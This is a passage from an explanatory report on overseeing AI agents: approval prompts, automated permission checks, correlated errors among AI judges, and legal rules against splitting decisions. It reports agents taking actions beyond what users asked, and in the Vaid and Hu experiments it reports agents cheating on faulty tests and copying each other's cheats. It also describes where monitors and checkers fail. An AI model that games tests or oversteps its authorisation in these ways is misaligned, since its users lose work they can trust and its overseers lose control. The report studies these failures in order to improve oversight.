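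Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These figures support the experiment, but less strongly than they seem to, because users chose their own setting, perhaps for different kinds of task, and an AI model graded the harm.

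People can do much better in other conditions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who were asked to approve each action separately blocked 59.6% of these on average.

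Several differences could explain the gap. The study used only 18 prompts, which described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions deserved refusal. A programmer may go through hundreds of harmless commands before reaching a dangerous one. The participants also judged some actions much better than others. About 79% refused to let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% refused an unrequested call to the airport.

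Yan also tested whether fewer prompts would help. In one version, a model automatically approved eight harmless actions, and participants reviewed the other ten, including all seven that went too far. They blocked 53.9% of those seven, so fewer prompts didn't make them noticeably more alert.

In a third version, people set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each rule, they could settle a whole class of decisions at once by allowing or forbidding the action, or they could have the assistant ask each time. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that the assistant asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of excessive actions.

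### An automated check in place of most prompts

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that a later version made it the default on every plan.

The design sorts actions by stakes. The agent can read files freely because reading changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project, because programmers keep earlier versions and can restore them. An AI model checks most other actions, including commands that could delete data, send it elsewhere or affect systems that other people use. This model receives the user's requests and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't influence it.

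When the agent joins several commands, the check treats them as one action and evaluates their combined effect.

If the check refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After repeated refusals, Claude Code goes back to asking a person. One refusal may be a false alarm, but several suggest a problem with the whole session. Counting refusals is a simple form of aggregate review, like the automatic loss limits in one of Knight Capital's trading groups.

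In an earlier test, Anthropic found that auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved. For example, it might treat a vague request to clean something up as consent to a destructive step.

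Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt. In the August announcement, it still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production systems (the systems a company's customers depend on). That advice is sensible, but the study gives little reason to think a person will review such a change well if it is the 200th prompt of the day.

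Software can also limit the damage without judging each command, by confining the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer from which it can't reach anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that approving actions automatically inside a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. Like a hard limit on a trading position, a sandbox restricts the total damage however many commands the agent runs. But someone has to set its boundaries correctly, and many useful jobs require the agent to reach outside them.

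### When the limits of a request are missing

The automated check looks much weaker in an independent test from November 2026. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 128 routine jobs, such as deleting old files or restarting services. Many requests left it unclear what the agent was allowed to touch. The researchers measured how often each agent's automatic check approved actions outside the intended limits.

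| Coding agent | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Same actions approved, limits added to request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 8% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 93% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | 80% | 20% |

These results are consistent with the 89% detection rate in Anthropic's study. The commands in that study were clearly dangerous, whereas many of these looked ordinary and were wrong only because, for example, the files belonged to a colleague. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. A human reviewer with the same information might have approved them too.

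Yang and colleagues replaced the checking models with stronger ones, which did not help Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code approved fewer out-of-scope actions, but only because the stronger model declined to give a verdict and the system counted that as denying permission. Claude Code also blocked far more legitimate work.

Stating the limits worked much better. For a cleanup job, the added sentence might say that the agent could delete only files belonging to a certain person and project. The checks then approved far fewer of the same out-of-scope actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents redid the jobs from the start with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Because one sentence about the whole job improved every later decision, a programmer with a few minutes for oversight may do better to write that sentence than to read another 20 prompts.

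However, the researchers took the added sentences from the test's answer key, so the sentences were always correct and complete. A real programmer may forget a limit or not know about it. The test was also deliberately ambiguous, and the Claude Code figures are based on only 24 out-of-scope actions.

In one run, even with clear limits, the Codex check approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated low for authorisation and medium for risk. Its reasons for 15 of the 16 mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible, so the low stakes of a single action had become a reason to overlook the user's instructions.

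### Approving less and interrupting more

Even before auto mode became the default, experienced Claude Code users were more likely than new users to let it run without any manual approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude does between one message from the user and the next time it stops. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step in advance and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

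Turning off permission prompts and interrupting when needed may be a good strategy, but the figures don't establish that it is safer than approving each step. Refusing a prompt doesn't count as an interruption, but people who have turned prompts off have to interrupt to correct the agent. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people were watching less closely. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The next, at 17%, was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Neither figure measures how many harmful actions people prevented.

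Interrupting an agent also works only if somebody notices the problem in time. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes, about as long as Knight's router ran. A programmer can stop an agent that is slowly rewriting the wrong files, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone reads it.

Few actions seem to be that final. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If only those needed approval, an agent would ask for it twice in every 250 actions, on average. The estimate comes from Claude's classifications, and Anthropic could see each action only in isolation. A step that looks reversible by itself may not be as part of a longer job.

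### Oversight saturation

The Gradient Institute, which prepared *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* for the Australian government in August 2026, warns that oversight saturation, where reviewers can't keep up with the agents, can begin long before any visible failure. The reviewers keep approving actions without properly checking them, the records list a human approval for each one, and nobody notices that the approvals have become meaningless. Over time, reviewers may also lose the skills needed to judge the work.

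Mitchell and colleagues make the same argument more forcefully, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on studies of automation and AI use, and much of the evidence on lasting loss of skill comes from other kinds of work. But they point to a harm that a count of missed commands doesn't measure. A programmer who has approved an agent's changes for a year without reading them may no longer understand the software well enough to recognise a bad one.

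Reviewers can make better approval decisions when they have more information. If they judge each request alone, they can miss harm that results from several requests together. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) therefore tested different ways of showing reviewers what had come before. Each of 80 volunteers made 12 decisions about an agent doing office work, half of which involved an unsafe request.

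| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the improvement over the short description is large. But at 33 seconds each, 200 approvals would take nearly two hours. A programmer running five agents that each made 200 requests a day would spend more than nine hours a day answering them.

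*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends limiting the number of reviews per person. If the agents request more reviews than the limit allows, the organisation has to slow them down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Automated rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions, leaving people to judge those that are unusual, irreversible or likely to have a large effect. Reviewers also need the power to stop an agent and undo its work, because approving its actions doesn't by itself give them control over it.

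The report also advises organisations to put known errors among the real requests and measure how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic's experiment did this with paid testers, and an employer could do it regularly with its own staff. If a company inserted 100 harmless commands made to look dangerous over a few months and its programmers refused only 14, it would know that their approvals offered little protection, even if no agent had yet done any damage.

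## Dividing a decision among several AI agents

If people can't keep up with one agent's requests, a company could have other agents check its work. When several agents share a decision, more than one of them may be able to stop a harmful outcome, or none may. This depends on who controls each step and whether the agents make the same mistakes.

### Three factories, then six

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) explains the problem with an example of three factories beside three lakes. Factory 1 can dump its waste in Lake A or B, Factory 2 in B or C, and Factory 3 in C or A. If two factories use the same lake, its fish die. The factories choose in order, and each sees the earlier choices.

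Mohsen and Naumov count an agent as responsible for a harm if, at some point beforehand, it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. Here, the harm is fish dying in any lake. Suppose Factory 1 chooses A and Factory 2 chooses C. Factory 3 can then decide only which lake's fish to kill, so it is not responsible. Factory 2 is not responsible either, because if it had chosen B, Factory 3 could still have chosen A and killed the fish there. Factory 1 also had no strategy that guaranteed the fish would survive. The fish die and no factory is responsible, which Mohsen and Naumov call a responsibility gap. Four of the six harmful outcomes have this gap.

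Putting Factories 2 and 3 under one company closes the gap, because that company can always complete a safe set of choices, but combining Factories 1 and 2 leaves the gap open.

The larger example adds Factories 4, 5 and 6, which have the same choices as 1, 2 and 3. Four factories can now reach each lake, and its fish die only if all four use it. A single AI agent that assigns all six discharges can put two in each lake. If the fish die, that agent is responsible, but no other agent could have corrected its mistake.

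Suppose instead that an agent called Pink controls the first three factories and one called Purple controls the last three. Pink can put one discharge in each lake. Only two of Purple's factories can reach any given lake, so no lake receives more than three discharges. Purple can protect the fish in the same way, whatever Pink has done, so the fish die only if both agents fail to do this.

A system has peer k-oversight if at least k agents are responsible for each harmful outcome. The single agent provides one-oversight, and Pink and Purple provide two-oversight. Mohsen and Naumov work out the first three rows of this table, and the same reasoning gives the last two.

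| Who controls the factories | Number of agents | Fewest agents responsible if fish die |
|---|---|---|
| One agent controls all six | 1 | 1 |
| Agents control 1 and 4, 2 and 5, 3 and 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Pink controls 1–3, Purple controls 4–6 | 2 | 2 |
| Each factory has its own agent | 6 | 2 |
| Pink controls 1–3, and 4, 5 and 6 each have their own agent | 4 | 3 |

Six agents can give no more protection than two. If each factory has its own agent, the first three can crowd a lake without any of them having a sure way to avoid it, as in the smaller example. If those three decisions are kept together, Pink always has a safe choice. Splitting the last three then helps, because two different agents can each refuse to use the crowded lake.

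### What the theorems establish

The paper's first theorem shows that if any division of control achieves k-oversight, some division among just k agents does too. The second gives an algorithm that finds such a division or proves that none exists, in time polynomial in the number of possible positions. No division gives two-oversight for the three factories.

The construction labels each position with the number of wrong moves that separate it from certain harm. One agent makes all the decisions at positions numbered 1, another makes those at positions numbered 2, and so on up to k. Which agent controls a factory may therefore depend on what the earlier factories did. No move lowers the number by more than one, and every decision includes a move that doesn't lower it. To reach the harm, the system has to pass down through every number, so each of the k agents must make at least one mistake.

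This requires a complete map of the possible moves that marks the harmful outcomes. Such a map might exist for a pollution permit system, but not for a coding agent that chooses its next command after seeing which tests failed. The theorems also assume that agents take turns and that no two agents control the same decision.

The definition of responsibility is based on what an agent could have done, whether or not the agent knew it could. Pink and Purple need to know very little, since each can spread out its own discharges. But in the three-agent arrangement, an agent has to know which lake already has two discharges before it can tell which choice is safe.

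Votes cast at the same time don't fit the model well. In another of the paper's examples, three agents vote on whether to spare a cat, and all three vote to kill it. No agent could have changed the result by voting differently, so none of them is responsible under this definition, though most people would blame all three. Mohsen and Naumov discuss other definitions that would cover this case.

Two-oversight guarantees only that two agents could each prevent the harm. If Pink and Purple each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, the fish die at most once in 10,000 tries. If they always fail together, the fish can die once in 100 tries, as often as with one agent.

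### Do models make independent mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

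Agents can easily share more mistakes than they would by picking wrong answers at random, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would fool careful people too. But the reason two agents make the same mistake matters little for oversight, since the second still fails to correct the first.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market using real résumés. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used various language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but applying to 20 firms gave an applicant far fewer than 20 independent chances.

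Agents that check each other's work are acting as judges, and Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Their measure of similarity is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would give the same answer. If two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, they would agree about 65% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is about 0.42, on a scale where independent models score 0 and identical ones score 1. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

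Nine models judged other models' written answers without seeing the correct answers. One judge, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from a Llama model made by Meta. But the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51% right against the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

Across all the judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it averaged 0.84. This was partly because more accurate models deserve higher scores and also resemble good judges. After Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. They did not prove that similarity causes the favouritism, which would require making a model less similar to the judge without changing its ability. In a separate comparison of 130 models, they found that more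 capable models made more similar mistakes.

Newer models still have this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the others often outvoted it.

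### How many votes a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts correlation into a number of independent votes. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the panel is worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The divisor is the same factor that increases the variance of a lender's losses when loans go bad together. Kohli had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above about 2.6.

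The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine members agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Treating a unanimous AI panel as near-certain would therefore be a serious mistake. The correct answers came from a majority of 100 people, and some questions were ambiguous, so a few of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only about 2.7 independent votes.

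Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 maths problems. All of them failed on the same 17 (5.2%), so no vote or choice among those models could have solved these problems. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted that all of them would fail on about 2%.

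How often models fail together also depends on the format of the question. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 science questions, all the models failed together on 10 of them. They had never all failed on the same question when the options were present. Agents rarely choose from a list of four answers in real work, so multiple-choice tests may make a group of models look safer than it is.

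### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also acquire the same fault by reading each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments, with the design and main tests fixed in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault. In the first experiment, 7% of the agents working alone cheated.

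Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code, marked "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated. In a further experiment, Vaid traced much of this cheating to a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests was accepted. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

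To test how far cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that were always honest. Among the remaining agents, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

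That gap may overstate the neighbours' influence, since a problem that tempts one agent to cheat probably tempts its neighbours as well. The smaller experiments are better evidence of causation because Vaid gave agents the same problems and changed only what the record contained.

Rejecting a cheat did not undo its influence on other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the code in the record also cheated. In another, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. An agent that knew the cheat had failed review could still learn from it how to pass the test.

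Warnings worked better if they came early. After an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record had already marked as accepted.

### How closely the experiments resemble real work

All of Vaid's tasks came from a set of at most 20 programming problems, and none could be passed honestly. Most real tasks have an honest solution, so agents have less reason to copy a trick. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. The cheating also didn't always persist, since none of 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

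The main features of the experiments also exist outside them. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) notes that many agents run on the same underlying models. Stein also found that tools for taking action, such as editing files or sending emails, rose from 27% of agents' tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. But Stein describes harms from the combined behaviour of many agents as mostly theoretical so far. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that agents will meet increasingly often in shared code and markets, but with great uncertainty about what this will look like at scale.

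### Varied models or a separate checker?

Using different models helps a little if they are similarly accurate. In one of Chen's tests, groups of three different models with similar accuracy beat three answers from the best model by 2.7 percentage points on average. On maths problems the gain was smaller and could have been due to chance. When the models differed widely in quality, voting usually did worse than the best model alone. Buying models from several companies doesn't ensure variety, since the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different companies.

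Variety may be more useful against copying, because models differ so much in how readily they copy. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where Vaid showed it a cheat that had been accepted, while most OpenAI models often copied. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found nearly the reverse with older models. They showed agents five solutions from a model that had learned during training to trick the testing software. Claude Opus 4.7 then used such tricks in 74% of its own submissions, and GPT-5.5 did so in 0.2%. A company can't assume from one test that a model will resist copying in another setting, but a mixed team is more likely to include one that resists.

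That agent protects the others' work only if it can stop a bad submission. In the terms of the lakes example, it is responsible for the outcome if it can block the final step, but not if it can only post a warning, which the others may ignore.

The case for a separate checker is stronger. Vaid's reviewer rejected nearly every cheat even though it ran on the same model as the agents that cheated, so giving an agent a different job can help without changing the model. A system could accept code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, as Vaid recommends. It could also remove rejected code from the shared record, though nobody has tested whether this stops cheats from spreading. Hu and colleagues found that a separate checker let fewer cheats through but sometimes rejected genuine solutions, which adds to the burden of each check.

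The best checker may be a simple program rather than a language model. In the six-factory example, a program could count the discharges into each lake and block the fourth. The blocked factory could always use its other lake, because five earlier discharges can't put three in each of two lakes. Such a program can have its own faults, but it won't share the agents' misconceptions or copy their cheating.

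## How the law decides what counts as one decision

A law that demands more review for important decisions has to define where one decision ends and the next begins. That is much harder to agree on than the unit a program should count when it limits discharges into a lake. The lender's rule about a manager's signature, for example, applies to one increase at a time, so eight increases of $1,000 in a row need no signature. The lender could instead apply the rule to each customer's total increase over a calendar year. It would then have to know which accounts belong to the same customer, and increases on December 31 and January 1 would still count separately.

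Legislators and courts have handled this problem in several ways. Each depends on a different kind of evidence.

### Small tasks under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because its developer intends it for a use listed in Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, credit and policing. Since the test is the system's purpose rather than an amount of money, a developer can't avoid it by making each decision smaller. But a developer can divide the work into tasks and argue that each is too minor to count as high-risk.

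Article 6(3) leaves room for that argument. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, includes the exemption. A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. It has to meet at least one of four conditions:

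- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for a later assessment.

A system that profiles people does not qualify. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their job performance.

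Developers judge for themselves whether they qualify. They must write down their reasons before they sell the system or put it into service, show them to the authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission proposed changing the registration rules in November 2025, but the deal legislators reached in May 2026 requires registration, according to Digital Policy Alert. Officials could use the database for a simple review of a company's systems as a group, since they might notice that one company had registered a dozen "narrow" tools for hiring.

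The exemption does not depend on scale. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that meets one of the four conditions needs no separate assessment of how much risk it poses. A tool that misfiles 1% of job applications has the same status under the exemption whether it handles 500 applications or 50 million. When the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, however, it must take into account how widely people use such systems, how many people they could harm, and how easily anyone could reverse the outcome.

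The condition about patterns makes one kind of aggregate review easier. In an example from the draft, a tool that searches anonymised records of past hiring decisions for signs of bias is exempt. A similar tool that evaluated the recruiters' personal characteristics would not be exempt, because it would be profiling them.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives December 2, 2027 as the start date for the uses in Annex III, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys. The European Commission was supposed to issue its guidelines by February 2, 2026, but did not publish the draft until May 19. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the final version is due by the end of the year. The draft is not binding, and its details may change.

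### A hiring process in three tools

Suppose an employer receives 5,000 applications and uses three AI tools. One sorts the information in each CV into a searchable database, a second writes a one-paragraph summary of each application, and a third ranks the applicants. A recruiter then reads the top 100 applications.

The sorting tool is exempt if it works alone, and the draft guidelines include a nearly identical example. The tool may put degrees into standard categories, but it may not label applications as more or less useful.

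The ranking tool is high-risk, even though the recruiter makes the final choice and can override it. According to the European Commission, a developer can't take a system out of the high-risk category just by adding a human reviewer. That seems right here, because the recruiter never sees 4,900 of the 5,000 applications. The tool also predicts how suitable each person is, which is profiling, so the exemption doesn't apply.

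The summarising tool is the hardest to classify. It may be exempt if it only restates facts, such as the applicant's past jobs, but it is high-risk if it evaluates the applicant. A one-paragraph summary of a long application leaves most of it out, and choosing what to leave out requires judging what matters. In the MONA experiment, each loan summary looked reasonable by itself, yet its tone revealed the applicant's nationality to the next step. An official who read a few of the employer's summaries could easily mistake them for neutral descriptions. Comparing the summaries of similar applicants would be a better test.

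| Tool | Working alone | Feeding into the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts CVs into a database | Exempt | High-risk |
| Summarises applications | Depends on whether it evaluates applicants | High-risk |
| Ranks applicants | High-risk | High-risk |

The last column follows from the draft's rule against splitting. If several AI systems form part of a larger one and together materially influence a decision about a person, the Commission treats them as a single system. The sorting tool loses its exemption if the ranking tool works from the sorting tool's database. This makes sense, because a sorting tool that filed every foreign degree under "other" could push good applicants down the ranking. The sorting tool keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its output doesn't affect how anyone examines an application.

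The draft extends the same rule to AI agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, but the test is still the purpose the developer intended. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt point out in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that agents are not necessarily high-risk under the Act. Suppose a manager tells a general-purpose office agent to find the five best applicants in a folder. The agent may sort, summarise and rank them in a few minutes, even though its developer never offered it for hiring. Another provision of the Act gives a company the developer's duties if it turns an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose, but a manager who types one sentence may not realise this has happened.

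Classifying AI by its purpose works better for advertising. AI that places targeted job ads is high-risk if it profiles people, because it affects who learns about a vacancy. Showing an ad once matters little, but the classification applies to the whole system that chooses who sees the ads. AI that places ads based only on a web page's content is outside this category.

### When a score is the decision

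Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right under Article 22 not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions exist, such as when the person explicitly consents, but even then they can usually ask for human intervention and contest the result. Companies could avoid these rules if one firm's software calculated a score and an employee of another firm signed a refusal based on it.

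The EU's Court of Justice dealt with such an arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

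On December 7, 2023, in case C-634/21, the court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was low.

The judges reasoned that a "decision" can include several acts. If they had treated the score as preparation and only the refusal as a decision, the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. The lender generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency wouldn't have to explain it because it hadn't made a decision. The ruling therefore places the duty to explain on whichever company performs the step that largely determines the outcome.

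The Article 22 test depends on what the lender does with the score, whereas the AI Act's test depends on the system's intended purpose. A single refusal can't show how much the lender relied on the score. If a lender's staff refuse 970 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, they are probably relying on the score, though they might have studied each file and reached the same view. The lender could find out by giving its staff some test files with altered scores and counting how often their decisions changed. Deciding whether Article 22 covers one person's refusal may therefore require evidence about many people.

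Later that month, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling to software that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work. It sent the case back to a lower court to establish how far the estimate determined what the employment service's advisers decided.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the agency had used their data to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the agency claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

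These rulings treat the steps behind one person's outcome as one decision, but they don't add up the outcomes of different people. Article 22 also requires the effect on the person to be significant. A $1,000 increase in a credit limit, or one missed showing of a job ad, would probably fall below that threshold every time.

### Linked projects and divided payments

Environmental law has dealt with the splitting of projects for decades. EU countries must assess projects likely to have significant environmental effects. Ireland had exempted many projects below certain sizes and had not required an assessment for any peat extraction project, even as machines destroyed valuable bogs. In 1999 the Court of Justice ruled against Ireland because size limits that ignore cumulative effects can allow every project of a certain type to escape assessment. In 2004 it rejected Spain's argument that a 13.2-kilometre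 stretch of railway was too short to need a full assessment. The judges reasoned that accepting this argument would let authorities avoid the law by dividing any long line into short sections.

Officials who enforce these rules don't have to prove that anyone meant to avoid an assessment, but they do need a way to link the parts. They can often use location, since the sections of a railway meet and the diggers work on the same bog. It is harder to link projects that different companies run in different places. In 2025 the US Supreme Court ruled that an agency reviewing an 88-mile railway in Utah didn't have to assess the oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage, because those were separate projects.

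American law on cash transactions relies partly on intent. Banks must report cash transactions above a threshold, and they must add together same-day transactions that they know are for the same person. Someone could still spread transactions across several banks so that none of them sees the total. Congress therefore made it a crime to split transactions in order to avoid a report.

In 1988 a gambler named Waldemar Ratzlaf brought $100,000 in cash to pay part of a debt to a casino in Reno. When he learned that the casino would have to report any payment over $10,000, he went from bank to bank buying cheques, each for less than that amount. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because the jury could convict him without finding that he knew such splitting was illegal. Congress removed the need to prove that knowledge the same year, but prosecutors must still prove that the person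 meant to avoid the report.

Intent is a poor test for software. Suppose the lender trains its model to raise credit limits quickly, and the model learns that increases of $1,000 go through without delay. It could start making eight small increases instead of one large one, though nobody planned to avoid the manager's signature. A rule against deliberate evasion might miss this, but a rule that adds up each customer's increases would catch it. Adding them up requires records that link the parts, such as the parent order that let Citigroup's staff cancel many child orders at once.

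### Proposals for overseeing AI agents

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing AI agents. The report acknowledges that people can't approve every action in a long chain, and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Companies can combine these with live monitoring, help from other AI systems, and batch review, in which a person checks many actions together. They can also relax the approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. Companies don't have to follow these recommendations.

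Asking for approval before irreversible actions would help prevent disasters such as a deleted database. It would do less to prevent harm from many reversible steps, because each step could be too minor to require a person's attention.

Batch review could catch such harm if the batches are well chosen. A reviewer would notice the pattern in all eight increases for one customer, but probably not in the model's latest 200 actions, each for a different customer. The companion report also describes a Google Cloud proposal to group an agent's actions into chunks that a person can undo together. Such a chunk might also be a good unit for review, since the reviewer would see exactly what a reversal would cancel.

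Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators need to monitor agents while they operate. The AI Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries and fairly stable risks when it goes on sale, but an agent adapts as it works. They open with an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to staff who asked for them, and lost money over the month. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices but lost more than $1,000 at *The Wall Street Journal*. Gardhouse and colleagues stress that the problem was a pattern over the whole period rather than one bad output. The losses were trivial, so the example is better evidence of how such failures happen than of how much harm they do.

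Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, make a similar case for supervising AI while it operates, because correcting companies afterwards no longer controls the risk. They add that checking each company separately can fail, because one firm trains the model, another adapts it and a third uses it, and none sees the whole system. A fault may come from the way the parts interact, so it may appear only when the last firm uses them. Reed and colleagues would keep that firm mainly responsible, but give the others a share that reflects what they contributed, knew and could have prevented. Microsoft funded the work, though the proposal would increase the responsibilities of suppliers like Microsoft.

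A regulator that supervises many firms can also find totals that no single firm has. Even Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule that Knight Capital broke, requires each broker to limit only the orders that pass through its own systems, so a customer with three brokers can have three separate limits. Stock exchanges can watch prices and respond to the combined effect of those orders. Most uses of AI produce no signal like a market price, so a regulator would have to collect records from many companies and match them.

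### The objection that these duties are costly and vague

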